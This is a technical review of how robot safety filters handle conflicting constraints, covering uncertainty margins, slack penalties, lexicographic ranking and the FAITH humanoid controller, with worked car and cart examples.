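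This is the strongest result for UNISafe, although the test favoured it in some ways. Every replayed sequence was a failure, so a filter that froze the arm would have scored perfectly. The tower was also arranged nearly the same way each time. Seo and colleagues show that a person controlling the arm could still tilt and extract blocks with the filter running, but they give no failure or success rates.

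### Errors without disagreement

The uncertainty margin works only if the networks disagree when the world model is wrong. Cao and Bansal built a case in which they don't. Their simulated car crossed a slippery patch where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The disagreement stayed below the threshold until the car crashed. The images and steering commands resembled those in the training data, so the networks all made much the same wrong prediction.

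In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) used four simulated movement tasks to study the type of world model that UNISafe uses. They found that disagreement is a good sign of uncertainty about a single step but a poor sign of the error that builds up over many steps. Imagined sequences that started in unfamiliar states tended to drift back to familiar ones, so the disagreement faded while the predictions stayed wrong.

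UNISafe has some protection against this, because a single step above ε makes the score negative even if the disagreement fades afterwards. It has no such protection if many small errors add up and no single step exceeds ε. This could happen because its critic learns from imagined sequences of up to 30 steps.

Some hazards aren't visible in the images a filter receives. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested an arm that held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax overheated. A filter trained on ordinary camera images failed in 17 of 20 trials, while one that also used an infrared camera succeeded every time. The camera-only filter had no uncertainty margin, but adding one would probably not have helped much, because hot wax can look like cooler wax and networks given the same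 familiar image would tend to agree.

The networks can also all correctly predict that the outcome is random. UNISafe judges an action by its expected safety, so it may accept one that usually works but occasionally ends badly. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) trains the critic against a second network that selects the worst outcome that is plausible under the world model. Training penalizes the second network for choosing unfamiliar latents, because otherwise it could produce unrealistic disasters that make every action look unsafe. On a real robot arm, this method reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%.

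### A familiar failure or an unfamiliar escape

Suppose that the arm does end up in the state after the hard pull, perhaps because someone bumped the table. Continuing to pull leads to a known failure, and jerking sideways is unfamiliar, so the acceptable set is empty. But the jerk might work, since unfamiliarity only means that the model can't reliably predict the outcome. The joint critic can therefore flag a conflict in a state from which the arm could still save the tower.

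Seo and colleagues had a version of this problem with the simulated car. The car could avoid an obstacle by driving off the edge of the map, which was safe but did not appear in the data. To keep the critic from treating this as a failure, they used the car's true position to switch off the uncertainty penalty outside the map. An arm that relies on cameras does not have such information.

UNISafe is not designed for these states because it assumes that the robot starts in a safe and familiar state and that no unknown disturbances or visual distractions occur. From such a start, an exact joint critic would never let the arm make the hard pull, but a learned one might. Cao and Bansal tested UNISafe and other filters in a simulation where an arm had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. When they changed the timing of the model's predictions or delayed the camera images, UNISafe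 had the fewest failures, but it often stalled in states that it classed as unfamiliar and could not leave.

When even the fallback action is unfamiliar, Seo and colleagues leave the case to a separate monitor. They propose a simple version in which the robot stops and asks a person for help. In the Jenga setup, the filter kept working when they changed the colour of the target block, and it stopped the robot when the scene looked very different from the training data.

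Whether this rule helps after the hard pull depends on κ. With κ = 1, the fallback is the sideways jerk, which is unfamiliar, so the robot stops. With κ = 4, the fallback is to keep pulling. That action is familiar, so the rule doesn't apply, and the filter itself brings down the block. Checking the fallback's critic score as well as its disagreement would catch this, because the score is −1.

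## Choosing which constraint to give up

UNISafe fixes the trade-off between its two hazards during training. A filter with separate scores can make this kind of decision explicitly when no action passes. *ElastiQP* (Morton, Arrizabalaga and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a robot that has backed into a corner of its workspace while an obstacle moves towards it. The robot cannot stay within both boundaries and avoid the obstacle. The software still returns an action, which depends on weights the engineer sets. The robot stays in the corner and collides with the obstacle if the boundaries have the larger weight, and leaves the workspace if the obstacle does.

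ElastiQP solves quadratic programs, which most filters based on control barrier functions use to find the action that satisfies a set of constraints and is closest to the proposed one. The constraints are linear in the action and come from known dynamics. When they conflict, an ordinary solver reports that the problem is infeasible and leaves the robot without a command.

### Slack variables and their price

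A slack variable t is the amount by which a constraint may fall short. The filter replaces the requirement Q(s, a) ≥ 0 with Q(s, a) + t ≥ 0, where t cannot be negative. Any action is now allowed if t is large enough, so the filter adds a penalty to keep t small. For the car between the wall and the truck, with proposed action a₀, an absolute penalty means minimising

½(a − a₀)² + w₁t₁ + w₂t₂

A squared penalty uses ½w₁t₁² and ½w₂t₂² instead. Because the penalty for a small violation is almost zero, the filter will always violate a constraint slightly to get closer to the proposed action.

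The choice of penalty matters even when no constraints conflict. Suppose the car has only the wall to avoid and the controller proposes a = 0. The correct action is −0.5, which an absolute penalty gives exactly for any weight of at least 0.5. A squared penalty with a weight of 10 gives about −0.45, and the car hits a wall it could have avoided by braking a little harder. Even a weight of 1,000 leaves a shortfall of 0.0005.

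An absolute penalty can also be too weak. With a weight of 0.3, the filter would brake at only −0.3. The filter recovers the original solution only if the weight exceeds the constraint's multiplier in the original problem. Morton and colleagues found that these multipliers were often at most 1 in their robot problems, and they suggest a default weight of 1,000. The weight also caps the multiplier, whereas in Ma and colleagues' training method a multiplier grows without bound in an infeasible state. A multiplier at its cap marks a constraint that the solver has given up.

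When constraints conflict, squared penalties favour many small violations over one large one. Ten violations of 0.1 have a total squared penalty of 0.1, while a single violation of 1 has a penalty of 1. With absolute penalties, both cases total 1, and the solution with the lowest total penalty usually satisfies most constraints exactly.

Morton and colleagues compared solvers on control problems for a simulated humanoid with 28 degrees of freedom, making each problem infeasible by tightening a single constraint. ElastiQP violated one constraint, by 2.51. Of two solvers that minimise squared violations, the first violated 28 constraints by a total of 147, and the second violated 29 by a total of 3.10. The second solver's answer also violated the robot's equations of motion, so the robot could not have carried it out exactly.

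The solver must also be fast, because a controller of this kind typically needs a new command every millisecond. ElastiQP took less than 0.2 milliseconds on average, while one conventional solver took more than 90 milliseconds to report that there was no solution. The tests replayed recorded problems, so they show how each solver distributes violations but not what would have happened to the robot afterwards.

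### The rules applied to the car

The car's two scores always add up to −0.3, so the rules differ only in how they divide a shortfall of at least 0.3 between the wall and the truck. The table assumes that the filter penalizes shortfalls much more heavily than deviations from the proposed action. The last column shows what happens if someone multiplies the front critic's scores by 10, for example by changing its units.

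| Rule | Action | Front shortfall | Rear shortfall | Action after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the worst score | −0.35 | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.47 |
| Squared penalties, equal weights | −0.35 | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.50 |
| Absolute penalties, front weight twice the rear | −0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Absolute penalties, rear weight twice the front | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Wall ranked first | −0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
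| Truck ranked first | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.2 |

Maximising the worst score (the max-min action) and using squared penalties both produce a compromise that violates both constraints, so the car hits both the wall and the truck. Absolute penalties with unequal weights satisfy the more heavily weighted constraint exactly and give up the other.

With equal absolute weights, every action between −0.5 and −0.2 has the same total shortfall, so the filter picks the one closest to the proposed action. If the controller proposes a = 0, the filter chooses −0.2 and the car hits the wall. The same problem occurs when the weights differ too little. If the front weight is 2, the rear weight is 1 and the controller proposes full throttle, the filter still chooses −0.2, because staying closer to the proposal outweighs the difference between the weights. That difference would have to be at least 1.5 to keep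 the car from hitting the wall.

Rescaling leaves both rankings unchanged, because multiplying a score by a positive number does not change which action has the smallest shortfall. All the other rules need the critics to share a scale. With absolute penalties, rescaling the front critic has the same effect as multiplying its weight by 10, which reverses the decision in the fourth row. If one critic measures centimetres and another measures degrees of overheating, there is no natural common unit, so someone has to decide how many degrees are as bad as a centimetre.

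### A humanoid reaching into a cabinet

Compromises are sometimes the safest choice, even though the results for the car count against them. Chen, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Dexterous Safe Control for Humanoids in Cluttered Environments*, study a humanoid working in tight spaces. They cover its body with 19 spheres and give every pair of sphere and obstacle its own constraint. With 50 obstacles, that makes 950 constraints, plus 29 for body parts that could hit each other. Whenever a pair is closer than its required distance, its constraint requires the two to separate at or above a minimum speed.

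These requirements can conflict in several ways. An obstacle may approach a robot that has nowhere left to go. An arm may be in a position from which the hand cannot retreat fast enough. Or the robot's wrist may be between two parallel shelves that are too close together for it to keep the required distance from both. Each shelf's constraint then requires the wrist to move towards the other shelf, so the constraints rule out sliding the wrist out through the opening, even though that would be safe.

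If the filter ranked one shelf's constraint first, it would push the wrist away from that shelf at the minimum speed until the wrist hit the other shelf. A compromise falls short of both constraints by the same amount. It keeps the wrist at its current distance from each shelf and lets it slide out.

Chen and colleagues' projected safe set algorithm finds this compromise in two steps. It first finds the slacks with the smallest sum of squares that make the constraints solvable within the motors' limits, without regard to the task. It then fixes those slacks and finds the allowed action closest to the proposed one. For the car, the first step gives each constraint a slack of 0.15, which leaves −0.35 as the only allowed action, whatever the controller proposes.

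An alternative is to minimise the slacks and the distance to the proposed action together. Chen and colleagues also tested this version, with a weight of 10 on the slacks in the main comparison. With their formula and that weight, a full-throttle proposal would move the car's action from −0.35 to about −0.23, so the car would hit the wall harder because the controller had proposed going faster. The two-step method prevents the controller's proposal from influencing how much safety the filter gives up.

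The evidence comes from eight simulated tasks in which the robot reached for targets among still or moving obstacles. The two-step method violated its constraints less than the one-step version, but the one-step version often reached its targets better. When Chen and colleagues tried a wide range of weights, the one-step version could match the two-step method, but the best weight varied from task to task.

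A simple filter that executed the controller's action whenever the constraints conflicted did much worse. Its constraints were still feasible more often in many of the tasks, because the simulation let the robot's arms swing through obstacles into empty space, where few constraints applied. How often a filter finds an acceptable action is therefore a poor measure of safety on its own.

Chen and colleagues also tested the method on a real Unitree G1 humanoid while a person guided its arms inside a cabinet. The filter prevented collisions even when the person deliberately made risky movements, but they report no failure counts. The method assumes known geometry and motors that follow velocity commands accurately. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that safety is not guaranteed once the filter has to relax a constraint, because the size of the violation has no limit.

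### When small violations are harmless

Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, prove a limit on how far a robot can enter a buffer when it violates a barrier constraint. The result covers robots that control their velocity directly and keep a buffer around every obstacle. The constraint lets the distance to the edge of the buffer shrink by at most α times that distance per second. If the robot starts outside the buffer and its actions never violate the constraint by more than ν, it never gets further than ν/α into the buffer. With α = 2 per second and ν = 0.1 metres per second, that is 5 centimetres.

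Many small violations are therefore harmless if every buffer is wide enough to absorb them, but one large violation may exceed its buffer, which favours squared penalties. Gadipudi and colleagues use squared penalties in their training filter for robots that control acceleration, because a robot coasting towards an obstacle may have no acceleration that satisfies the constraint. None of their training runs had a collision. However, their bound is looser for these robots, and they rely on tests to show the robots are safe.

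The best rule for the car therefore depends on how overcautious each critic is, which the filter cannot determine from the scores because they are the same in all three of the following cases. If both critics score every action 0.2 too low, the compromise at −0.35 is safe, with 0.05 to spare on each side, whereas braking at −0.5 lets the truck hit the car. If only the rear critic is wrong, and scores actions 0.4 too low, braking at −0.5 avoids both collisions, whereas the compromise hits the wall. If both critics are exact, the compromise causes two collisions, whereas ranking the constraints causes one.

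### Ranking constraints

Under a lexicographic ranking, the filter first minimizes the slack of the highest-priority constraint, then minimizes the slack of the second without increasing that of the first, and so on. If the wall constraint ranks first, any action up to −0.5 gives the car a front slack of 0. Of these actions, −0.5 has the smallest rear slack, 0.3.

A ranking never accepts a slightly larger violation of a higher constraint in exchange for a much smaller violation of a lower one. This is a serious drawback when the higher constraint cannot be met anyway. The faster car, whose front score is −1.5 − a, cannot avoid the wall. Ranking the wall first still leads to full braking, with shortfalls of 0.5 in front and 0.8 behind. The car hits the wall more gently, but the truck also hits the car, which would not have happened at a = −0.2.

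Jia and How (2026), in *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences*, describe this way of relaxing constraints for robots whose controllers are generative models. Such a controller starts from random noise and refines it into several candidate paths. Their method adjusts each candidate to reduce a lower-ranked cost and corrects any adjustment that would raise a higher-ranked one. It then filters the candidates one rank at a time, keeping those whose cost at that rank is within a tolerance of the best remaining candidate's, so at least one always survives.

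In the main experiment, a simulated delivery robot had to reach 60 front doors. Its first priority was to avoid ground it could not cross, such as high kerbs, and its second was to stay off lawns. The table gives averages over three repeats.

| Method | Doors reached | Distance on lawns | Failures at a high step | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original controller | 44.3 | 9.24 m | 12.0 | 27.2 m |
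| Ranked selection only | 48.0 | 7.01 m | 9.0 | 27.2 m |
| Weighted sum, three best settings | 49.7–51.0 | 6.34–6.84 m | 5.7–8.3 | 27.4–27.7 m |
| Ranked adjustment and selection | 56.0 | 2.60 m | 2.0 | 36.9 m |

The ranking did better than the weighted sum on both priorities but produced longer routes. Jia and How attribute the weighted sum's weaker results to differences in trip length. A long trip can build up far more lawn cost than a short one, so a weight that keeps the priorities in order on one trip may reverse them on another.

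When the costs stayed in a similar range, a tuned weighted sum performed about as well as the ranking in a set of tasks where a robot arm moved objects. In another test, an arm had to follow a requested route between six posts. Both methods reached 100% success, but the weighted sum did so only at a weight of 1, while the ranking method did so with its own parameter anywhere from 0.1 to 1,000.

A small example with three priorities (walls, then lawns, then path length) shows that safe weights can be hard to choose. Only 5 of 20 weight settings avoided every wall. Weights of 30 for walls and 3 for lawns were safe, but raising the lawn weight to 10 made the path hit a wall in 189 of 200 runs.

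These results better support ranking a preference below a safety constraint than ranking one hazard below another, because a robot that crosses a lawn hurts nobody. The main experiments also had only one constraint above the lowest-ranked goal, so no conflict arose that would test how the slacks resolve one.

The robot also got trapped in 3 of the 180 trips, when it moved to a low-cost area and then could not climb back onto the pavement. The costs covered only a short predicted path, so they did not reflect the dead end. A safety critic is meant to cover a longer horizon, but separate critics can still fail to reveal a later conflict, as in the forked corridor.

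### Checking for conflicts in advance

When a filter uses barrier functions and the dynamics are known, engineers can test before deployment whether it will ever have to give up a constraint. Tan and Dimarogonas (2022), in *Compatibility checking of multiple control barrier functions for input constrained systems*, divide the safe region into small cubes. At the centre of each cube, they find the action that maximises the lowest constraint value. If that value is positive, the same action satisfies every constraint in some area around the centre, because the constraint values can change only at a limited rate between states. If this area covers the cube, the cube passes. Otherwise, they divide what remains into smaller cubes and repeat the check.

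If the test finishes, the result holds for every state in the region, not only for the centres. In one example, a point has to stay between two ellipses. With both inputs limited to between −3 and 3, the test proved in 169 seconds that every state in the region has an action that satisfies both constraints. With a limit of 2, it found a counterexample in 23 seconds.

In the counterexample, the outer constraint fails on its own, because the point is drifting outwards too fast for the weaker inputs to stop it. The two constraints don't really conflict. Their values always add up to 1, compared with −0.3 for the car, so some action would satisfy both if the inputs were unlimited. An engineer therefore can't tell from a failed test whether to change the constraints or install stronger motors.

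The test requires a bounded safe region, a convex set of inputs (any weighted average of two inputs in the set is also in the set), and dynamics in which the input enters linearly. It also requires limits on how fast the constraint values change. Like other grid methods, it is practical only for systems with few state variables, and this example had two.

Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames (2025), in *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, avoid the search by restricting the problem. They allow an upper and a lower limit on each of several quantities, such as a drone's height and tilt, if there are as many inputs as quantities and the inputs can steer each quantity independently. Adding the two constraints on one quantity cancels the input and leaves a positive multiple of the gap between the limits. This satisfies Molnar and Ames's condition, so the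 constraints never conflict. Like that condition, the proof assumes unlimited inputs.

*Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints* (Breeden and Panagou, 2022) accounts for limited inputs and lets engineers design each barrier function separately while keeping the combined problem solvable. But according to Chen and colleagues, the method has worked only on a problem with four dimensions and two constraints, and the computation took more than 1,000 seconds. For linear systems, *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) offers a certificate for part of the state space. Sah and Keshavan's test for identifying the constraints behind a conflict also assumes that inputs enter the dynamics linearly and that each vehicle's set of inputs is convex.

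None of these tests applies directly to learned critics for a robot with unknown dynamics. Even if one did, it would show only that there is always an action that every critic accepts, and that action could still be unsafe.

### Applying the rules to sampled actions

A learned critic can be any function of the action, so a quadratic program may not apply. The filter can still apply the same rules by sampling a list of actions, scoring each with every critic, and choosing the action whose worst score is best, or the one with the smallest penalty or the highest rank.

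Suppose the car's list contains −1, −0.6, −0.3, 0 and 0.5. Maximising the worst score selects −0.3, with shortfalls of 0.2 in front and 0.1 behind. Ranking the wall first selects −0.6, with a rear shortfall of 0.4. The rear shortfall would be only 0.3 at −0.5, but that action is not on the list. A longer list would reduce the extra shortfall, but the number of samples needed rises quickly with the number of joints in a robot.

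Jia and How use tolerances so that small errors in the costs don't decide the outcome, but tolerances must be set carefully. If the car's filter allowed a tolerance of 0.2 on the front shortfall, the action −0.3 would pass the first round, and the filter would choose it in the second because its rear shortfall is smaller. The car would then hit the wall, even though avoiding the wall was ranked first.

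Sampling also loses the guarantees. The filter can choose only from the candidates it draws so, as with Srinivasan and colleagues' filter, some other action might pass even when no candidate does. This is why choosing among the original controller's own paths brought only part of the improvement in the delivery experiment. Adding full braking, standing still and the action each critic rates safest to the list of candidates would be an easy precaution.

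Chen and Nan (2026), in *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics*, show that sampling can work well with a learned critic. Their filter uses random samples and the critic's slope to make small corrections at moderate risk, and hands control to a recovery policy at high risk. For a simulated arm reaching around obstacles, the filter cut the share of episodes with a collision from 70% to zero. When an arm had to move an object past a wall, it raised the number of collision-free runs from 9 to 130 out of 150. But the critic's two outputs, an estimate of the risk of contact and an earlier warning cost, both concern collisions, so the results provide little evidence about cases where two hazards compete.

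### Who sets the order

A fixed ranking suits hazards that differ greatly in importance, such as injuring a person and scratching a shelf. It is easy to state and check, and changing the units does not affect it. Graded penalties suit hazards of similar importance, where accepting a little more of one to avoid a lot of another makes sense, but they require a common scale that somebody has to justify.

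A filter can also combine the two approaches by ranking degrees of harm instead of whole hazards. The first rule for the car could be to keep both shortfalls at or below 0.2, which leaves the actions from −0.4 to −0.3. Ranking the wall first within that range gives −0.4, with shortfalls of 0.1 in front and 0.2 behind. This combination makes sense if harm rises steeply with the shortfall, but it is worse than the plain ranking if any contact is a disaster.

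Jia and How leave the order to the operator, the user or the application, and Morton and colleagues leave the weights to the user. Chen and colleagues weight all constraints equally and leave better choices to future work. They call their method tuning-free, and it does balance safety against the task without tuning, but choosing equal weights is still a decision about which body parts and obstacles matter. For the car, the same decision determines whether more of the risk falls on the people in the car or on the truck driver, who has no say in it.

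## A humanoid pushed towards a person: the least harmful action

Zhang and colleagues had to make this kind of choice for FAITH, their system for controlling a Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 motorised joints. The robot is next to a region that stands for a person. After a light push, it regains its balance and stays clear of the region. If the push is too hard for it to do both, it gives up its balance and falls away from the person.

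FAITH uses neural networks to learn how dangerous each action is and how to correct it. Unlike ElastiQP, it has no model of the robot's dynamics and solves no optimisation problem while the robot moves.

### Two aims and four networks

FAITH's objective depends on the safety value V(s). If V(s) is at least 0, the system should maximise reward while keeping the margin at or above 0. If V(s) is negative, it should minimise peak harm, regardless of reward.

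This pair of aims comes from *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022), in which Yu, Ma and colleagues trained a single controller for both. As in Feasible Actor-Critic, a multiplier for each state set how heavily safety counted. Zhang and colleagues object that reward and safety then conflict within the same network, and that adjusting the multipliers during training makes it unstable. FAITH uses separate networks for the two jobs.

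The safety critic learns from the discounted Bellman equation, which requires the best next action. Because that action is hard to find among commands for 29 joints, a second network, the backup actor, learns to output the action that the critic scores highest. A third network, the correction network, takes the state and the proposed action and outputs a change to that action. The fourth, the task controller, proposes the actions and learns from reward alone. While it trains, the robot executes the corrected actions, so the controller learns which proposals lead to corrections that reduce its reward. The finished robot runs only the task controller and the correction network.

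### One loss for both aims

Training adjusts the correction network to minimise

‖a − a₀‖² + w · max{ 0, δ − Q(s, a) }

Here a₀ is the proposed action, a is the corrected one, δ is the critic's threshold and w is a penalty weight that grows during training. This is an absolute penalty like ElastiQP's, but the network learns the corrected actions in advance.

If the car has only the wall to avoid, a large enough weight therefore gives exactly −0.5, as before. For the faster car, with a front score of −1.5 − a, the penalty is positive for every action and falls steadily as the car brakes harder. With w = 100 and δ = 0, if the controller proposes a = 0, the loss is lowest at a = −1, which is full braking.

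The same formula therefore makes the smallest sufficient correction when an acceptable action exists and approaches the highest-scoring action when none does. Earlier filters also fell back on the safest action, but they needed a rule to detect when no action was acceptable and switch. FAITH works without such a rule or a separate recovery controller.

### How close to the least harmful action

The penalty on changing the proposed action never quite disappears, so the filter may accept a little extra harm to stay closer to the proposal. Zhang and colleagues give a limit on how much. Let a* be the action with the highest score and â the one with the lowest loss. If no action is acceptable, the penalty is active everywhere, and since no action has a lower loss than â,

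‖â − a₀‖² − w Q(s, â) ≤ ‖a* − a₀‖² − w Q(s, a*)

Moving the scores to one side and dividing by w gives

Q(s, a*) − Q(s, â) ≤ ( ‖a* − a₀‖² − ‖â − a₀‖² ) / w ≤ D² / w

where D is the diameter of the action set, the largest distance between any two actions. The left-hand side is the extra predicted harm. If actions range from −1 to 1, D is 2, and with a weight of 100 the extra harm is at most 4/100 = 0.04.

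The bound gets looser as the number of joints grows. If each of 29 joint commands could range from −1 to 1, D² would be 29 × 4 = 116. A weight of 100 would then allow 1.16 metres of extra intrusion, and limiting it to a centimetre would take a weight of 11,600. Zhang and colleagues say only that their maximum weight is much greater than 1. The bound also assumes that the correction network minimises the loss for every input, and it applies to the harm the critic predicts, which may differ from the real harm.

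It also covers only one step. The critic scores an action as if every later action will keep peak harm as low as possible, but the filter makes the same compromise again at the next step. With an exact critic, the lowest peak harm still achievable can therefore rise by D²/w at every step.

### A cart that cannot stop in time

Zhang and colleagues' simplest test is a double integrator, a system in which the action sets the acceleration. It is like a cart on a track with walls at −1 and 1, whose acceleration is limited to between −1 and 1. The margin is 1 − |p|, where p is the position. The reward is highest at −2 and 2, beyond the walls, so the task always pulls the cart out of the safe region.

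At position 0.8, moving at speed 1 towards the wall at 1, the cart still has a margin of 0.2. Stopping from speed v under full braking takes a distance of v²/2, which is 0.5 here, so the cart stops at 1.3. It can't avoid overshooting the wall by at least 0.3, so the safety value is −0.3. Braking at half strength would double the stopping distance and raise the overshoot to 0.8.

The starting positions and speeds were random numbers between −1 and 1. This makes one start in twelve infeasible, and perfect braking from those starts overshoots by 0.15 on average. FAITH and a controller based on the exact solution both averaged 0.1499. From feasible starts, FAITH never violated the margin, and its return was −220.6, compared with −219.4 for the exact solution. An ordinary controller with a large penalty for violations in its reward did equally well on peak harm, but FAITH had the highest return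 of the learned methods that stayed safe.

The most informative results come from versions of FAITH with one part changed. The table shows these results for the cart and for Car-Circle, a standard simulated driving benchmark in which every starting state is feasible.

| Version | Cart: safe runs from feasible starts | Cart: mean peak harm from infeasible starts | Car-Circle: safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
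| FAITH | 100% | 0.150 | 100% |
| Twice the maximum weight | 100% | 0.150 | 100% |
| Half the maximum weight | 99.99% | 0.161 | 99.5% |
| A quarter of the maximum weight | 0.01% | 0.331 | 95.3% |
| No backup actions in the training data | 83.9% | 0.151 | 97.7% |
| Task controller trained without the filter | 97.5% | 0.166 | 98.4% |
| Search over 1,025 sampled actions | 100% | 0.150 | 96.9% |

For the cart, halving the weight did little damage, but halving it again removed almost all safety. Small compromises adding up over many steps would explain this. Suppose each action lasts 0.1 seconds and the controller always proposes full throttle. The cart is 0.1 short of the wall and moving at 0.5, so it needs 0.125 to stop. Braking more gently for one step moves the stopping point only slightly, so it adds little to the loss. With a weight of 25, the loss is lowest at an acceleration of about 0.28,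 so the filter lets the cart speed up. The cart then settles at a speed of 0.75 and drives past the wall.

A weight of 100 produces full braking at first, but once the cart has slowed, the filter lets it keep moving at 0.15. The cart stops only at weights of 400 or more. The bound holds at every step in all three cases, so a designer who chose the weight by the bound alone could be badly misled.

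The critic has to score the backup actor's actions during training, and it can do so reliably only if it has been trained on their outcomes. FAITH therefore executes the backup actor's actions in some training runs. Without this data, safety averaged 83.9% with a standard deviation of 27.9 points. Two training runs at 100% and one at about 52% would give these figures, so leaving out the data may do no harm in most runs but greatly reduce safety in a few.

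The sampling version keeps the proposed action if the critic accepts it. Otherwise it picks the nearest acceptable one of 1,025 sampled actions or, if there is none, the one with the highest score. This version took 18 times as long as the correction network and was less safe on Car-Circle, perhaps because a search tends to find actions that the critic overrates. It would also struggle with the humanoid, because setting each of 29 joints to just one of its two extremes gives more than 500 million combinations.

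Zhang and colleagues also froze a finished filter and trained a new task controller behind it. The new controller was safe in 99.98% of cart runs and every Car-Circle run, so one filter could work with several controllers.

### Walking past a person

For the humanoid, Zhang and colleagues mark protected regions on the floor and extend them upwards without limit. They cover the robot's 31 links with points and define peak harm as the furthest that any point gets into a region. The margin is therefore already a minimum over the whole body. A single critic covers every link, which rules out the leaky corner that separate critics for the arms and legs could produce.

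In the first task, the robot has to walk at a commanded speed without entering forbidden regions. It starts at rest outside them, so it could always stay safe by standing still. The comparison filter uses a control barrier function that treats the robot as a disc with a radius of 0.40 metres. The filter corrects the commanded walking velocity and leaves the joints to an ordinary walking controller. A gain sets how fast the disc may approach a region, and a gain of 0 forbids any approach.

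FAITH was safe in all but two of 4,096 simulated runs (99.95%) and kept 97% of the return that the walking controller earned without a filter. The barrier filter was equally safe with a gain of 0 or 0.1, but its return was 8–11% lower than FAITH's. With a gain of 1, its return nearly matched FAITH's, but it failed about 12 times. FAITH is the best of these, though a simple disc model comes surprisingly close when the robot only has to walk.

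### The push

The second task adds a push at the start of each run. Nobody knows exactly which of these starts are feasible, so Zhang and colleagues compare peak harm only in the runs that every method failed.

| Controller | Safe runs | Return | Mean peak harm in shared failures (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 21.53% | 123.2 | 0.253 ± 0.149 |
| Barrier filter, gain 0 | 84.52% | 115.5 | 0.172 ± 0.146 |
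| Barrier filter, gain 1 | 78.56% | 117.1 | 0.165 ± 0.140 |
| FAITH | 85.45% | 80.0 | 0.153 ± 0.184 |

Filtering clearly helps, but FAITH's lead over the best barrier filter is small. FAITH was safe in about 3,500 runs and the barrier filter in 3,462. If the runs were independent and the two filters were equally safe, chance would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time.

The evidence on peak harm is similarly weak. FAITH has the lowest average, but the spreads overlap heavily. FAITH failed 596 runs, so the filters share at most 596 failures. Even with that many, the gap of 0.012 to the nearest barrier filter would be only about 1.3 standard errors. FAITH also has the largest spread, so its worst intrusions may have been deeper than those of the barrier filters.

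FAITH earned a return of about 80, compared with about 116 for the barrier filters, because a robot that falls over stops earning reward for walking. Losing nearly a third of the return is a large sacrifice for 38 more safe runs out of 4,096. Whether it is too large depends on how the designers weigh a person's safety against the robot's task, and FAITH's design does not allow trading one for the other.

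The tests on a real G1 used boxes in place of a person. The robot recovered from a light push and fell away from the boxes after a strong one, landing on its legs and torso. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many of the hardware tests succeeded or failed.

### Why the robot gives up its balance

Zhang and colleagues decided before training that the person's safety takes priority over the robot's balance, although the robot appears to weigh the two itself. The margin depends only on the distance between the robot and the protected regions, and they state in a footnote that they do not count falling as unsafe. Balance matters only because a fallen robot earns less reward. Since the filter can override the task controller but not the other way round, the person's safety takes priority over everything in the reward.

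This definition also determines whether there is a conflict. Suppose that after a hard push the robot can stay upright by stepping into the person's space, or stay out of that space by falling. If falling counted as a hazard, the robot would be in a leaky corner. The designers removed this conflict by not treating falling as a hazard, so the state is feasible and the acceptable set contains the actions that make the robot fall outside the person's space.

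The reward also penalises contact forces that could damage the robot, more heavily on the head and hands than on the torso. The idea comes from *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which trained a G1 to fall with as little damage as possible. Its weights, based on replacement cost and importance, were 1,000 for parts such as the head and hands, 1 for parts such as the shoulders and 0.5 for parts such as the torso. SafeFall nearly eliminated collisions involving the fragile parts, but it protects only the robot and does not account for people who might be standing in the way.

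In FAITH, if the robot can fall clear of the person, the filter leaves the controller some choice, and the controller can propose a fall that protects the robot's head. If no action keeps the person safe, the large penalty weight dominates, and the filter would let the robot land on its head to reduce the intrusion by a few centimetres. Most people would probably accept putting a person before a machine in this way. That priority would be harder to defend if the protected region held a cardboard box, which the margin would treat the same way.

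An older system, described by Goswami, Yun and colleagues in *Direction-Changing Fall Control of Humanoid Robots*, made the ranking explicit. Its predictor constantly checked whether a fall had become unavoidable. If it had and nobody was nearby, the robot fell in the way that damaged it least. If people or objects were nearby, the robot steered its fall towards a gap between them by stepping to change which edge of its feet it would tip over and by moving its limbs to shift its momentum. In experiments, a small NAO robot surrounded by three dolls fell into the one empty sector.

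That design needs a reliable predictor and a quick switch, because a full-sized humanoid takes less than a second to fall after a mild push. FAITH needs neither, but its priorities are harder to see than those in the older system's flowchart, because they depend on which quantities the designers put in the margin and which in the reward.

There are good reasons to treat a fall as more than lost reward. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, study the same model of robot in a factory cell and count a fall as a hazard in itself. Cutting the power is the safe response for most machines, but a walking humanoid falls over without power, so they define its safe state as standing still in balance.

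*Toward Machine Risk Perception* (Wen, 2026) lists 126 events in which a humanoid endangered people. The most common of the twelve types was a fall onto a person, with 18 events. Half of the 126 events came from online videos, so the counts are a poor guide to how often such falls happen at work, but the danger is real. Designers do not yet have a finished standard to follow, because ISO's safety requirements for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright were still a committee draft in mid-2026.

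These concerns do not make FAITH's ranking wrong. Falling onto a protected region counts as an intrusion, so the critic discourages the most obvious danger. However, a robot that falls away from the person it has detected may land on someone it has not detected, and it has little control over what happens once it starts to fall. Ranking balance second, after protecting the person but before the task, would at least keep balance from competing with walking speed.

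### What peak harm leaves out

A worst-case measure such as peak harm is suited to checking whether a violation can be avoided. But once a violation is certain, people also care about how long it lasts, how many people it affects and how badly it hurts them.

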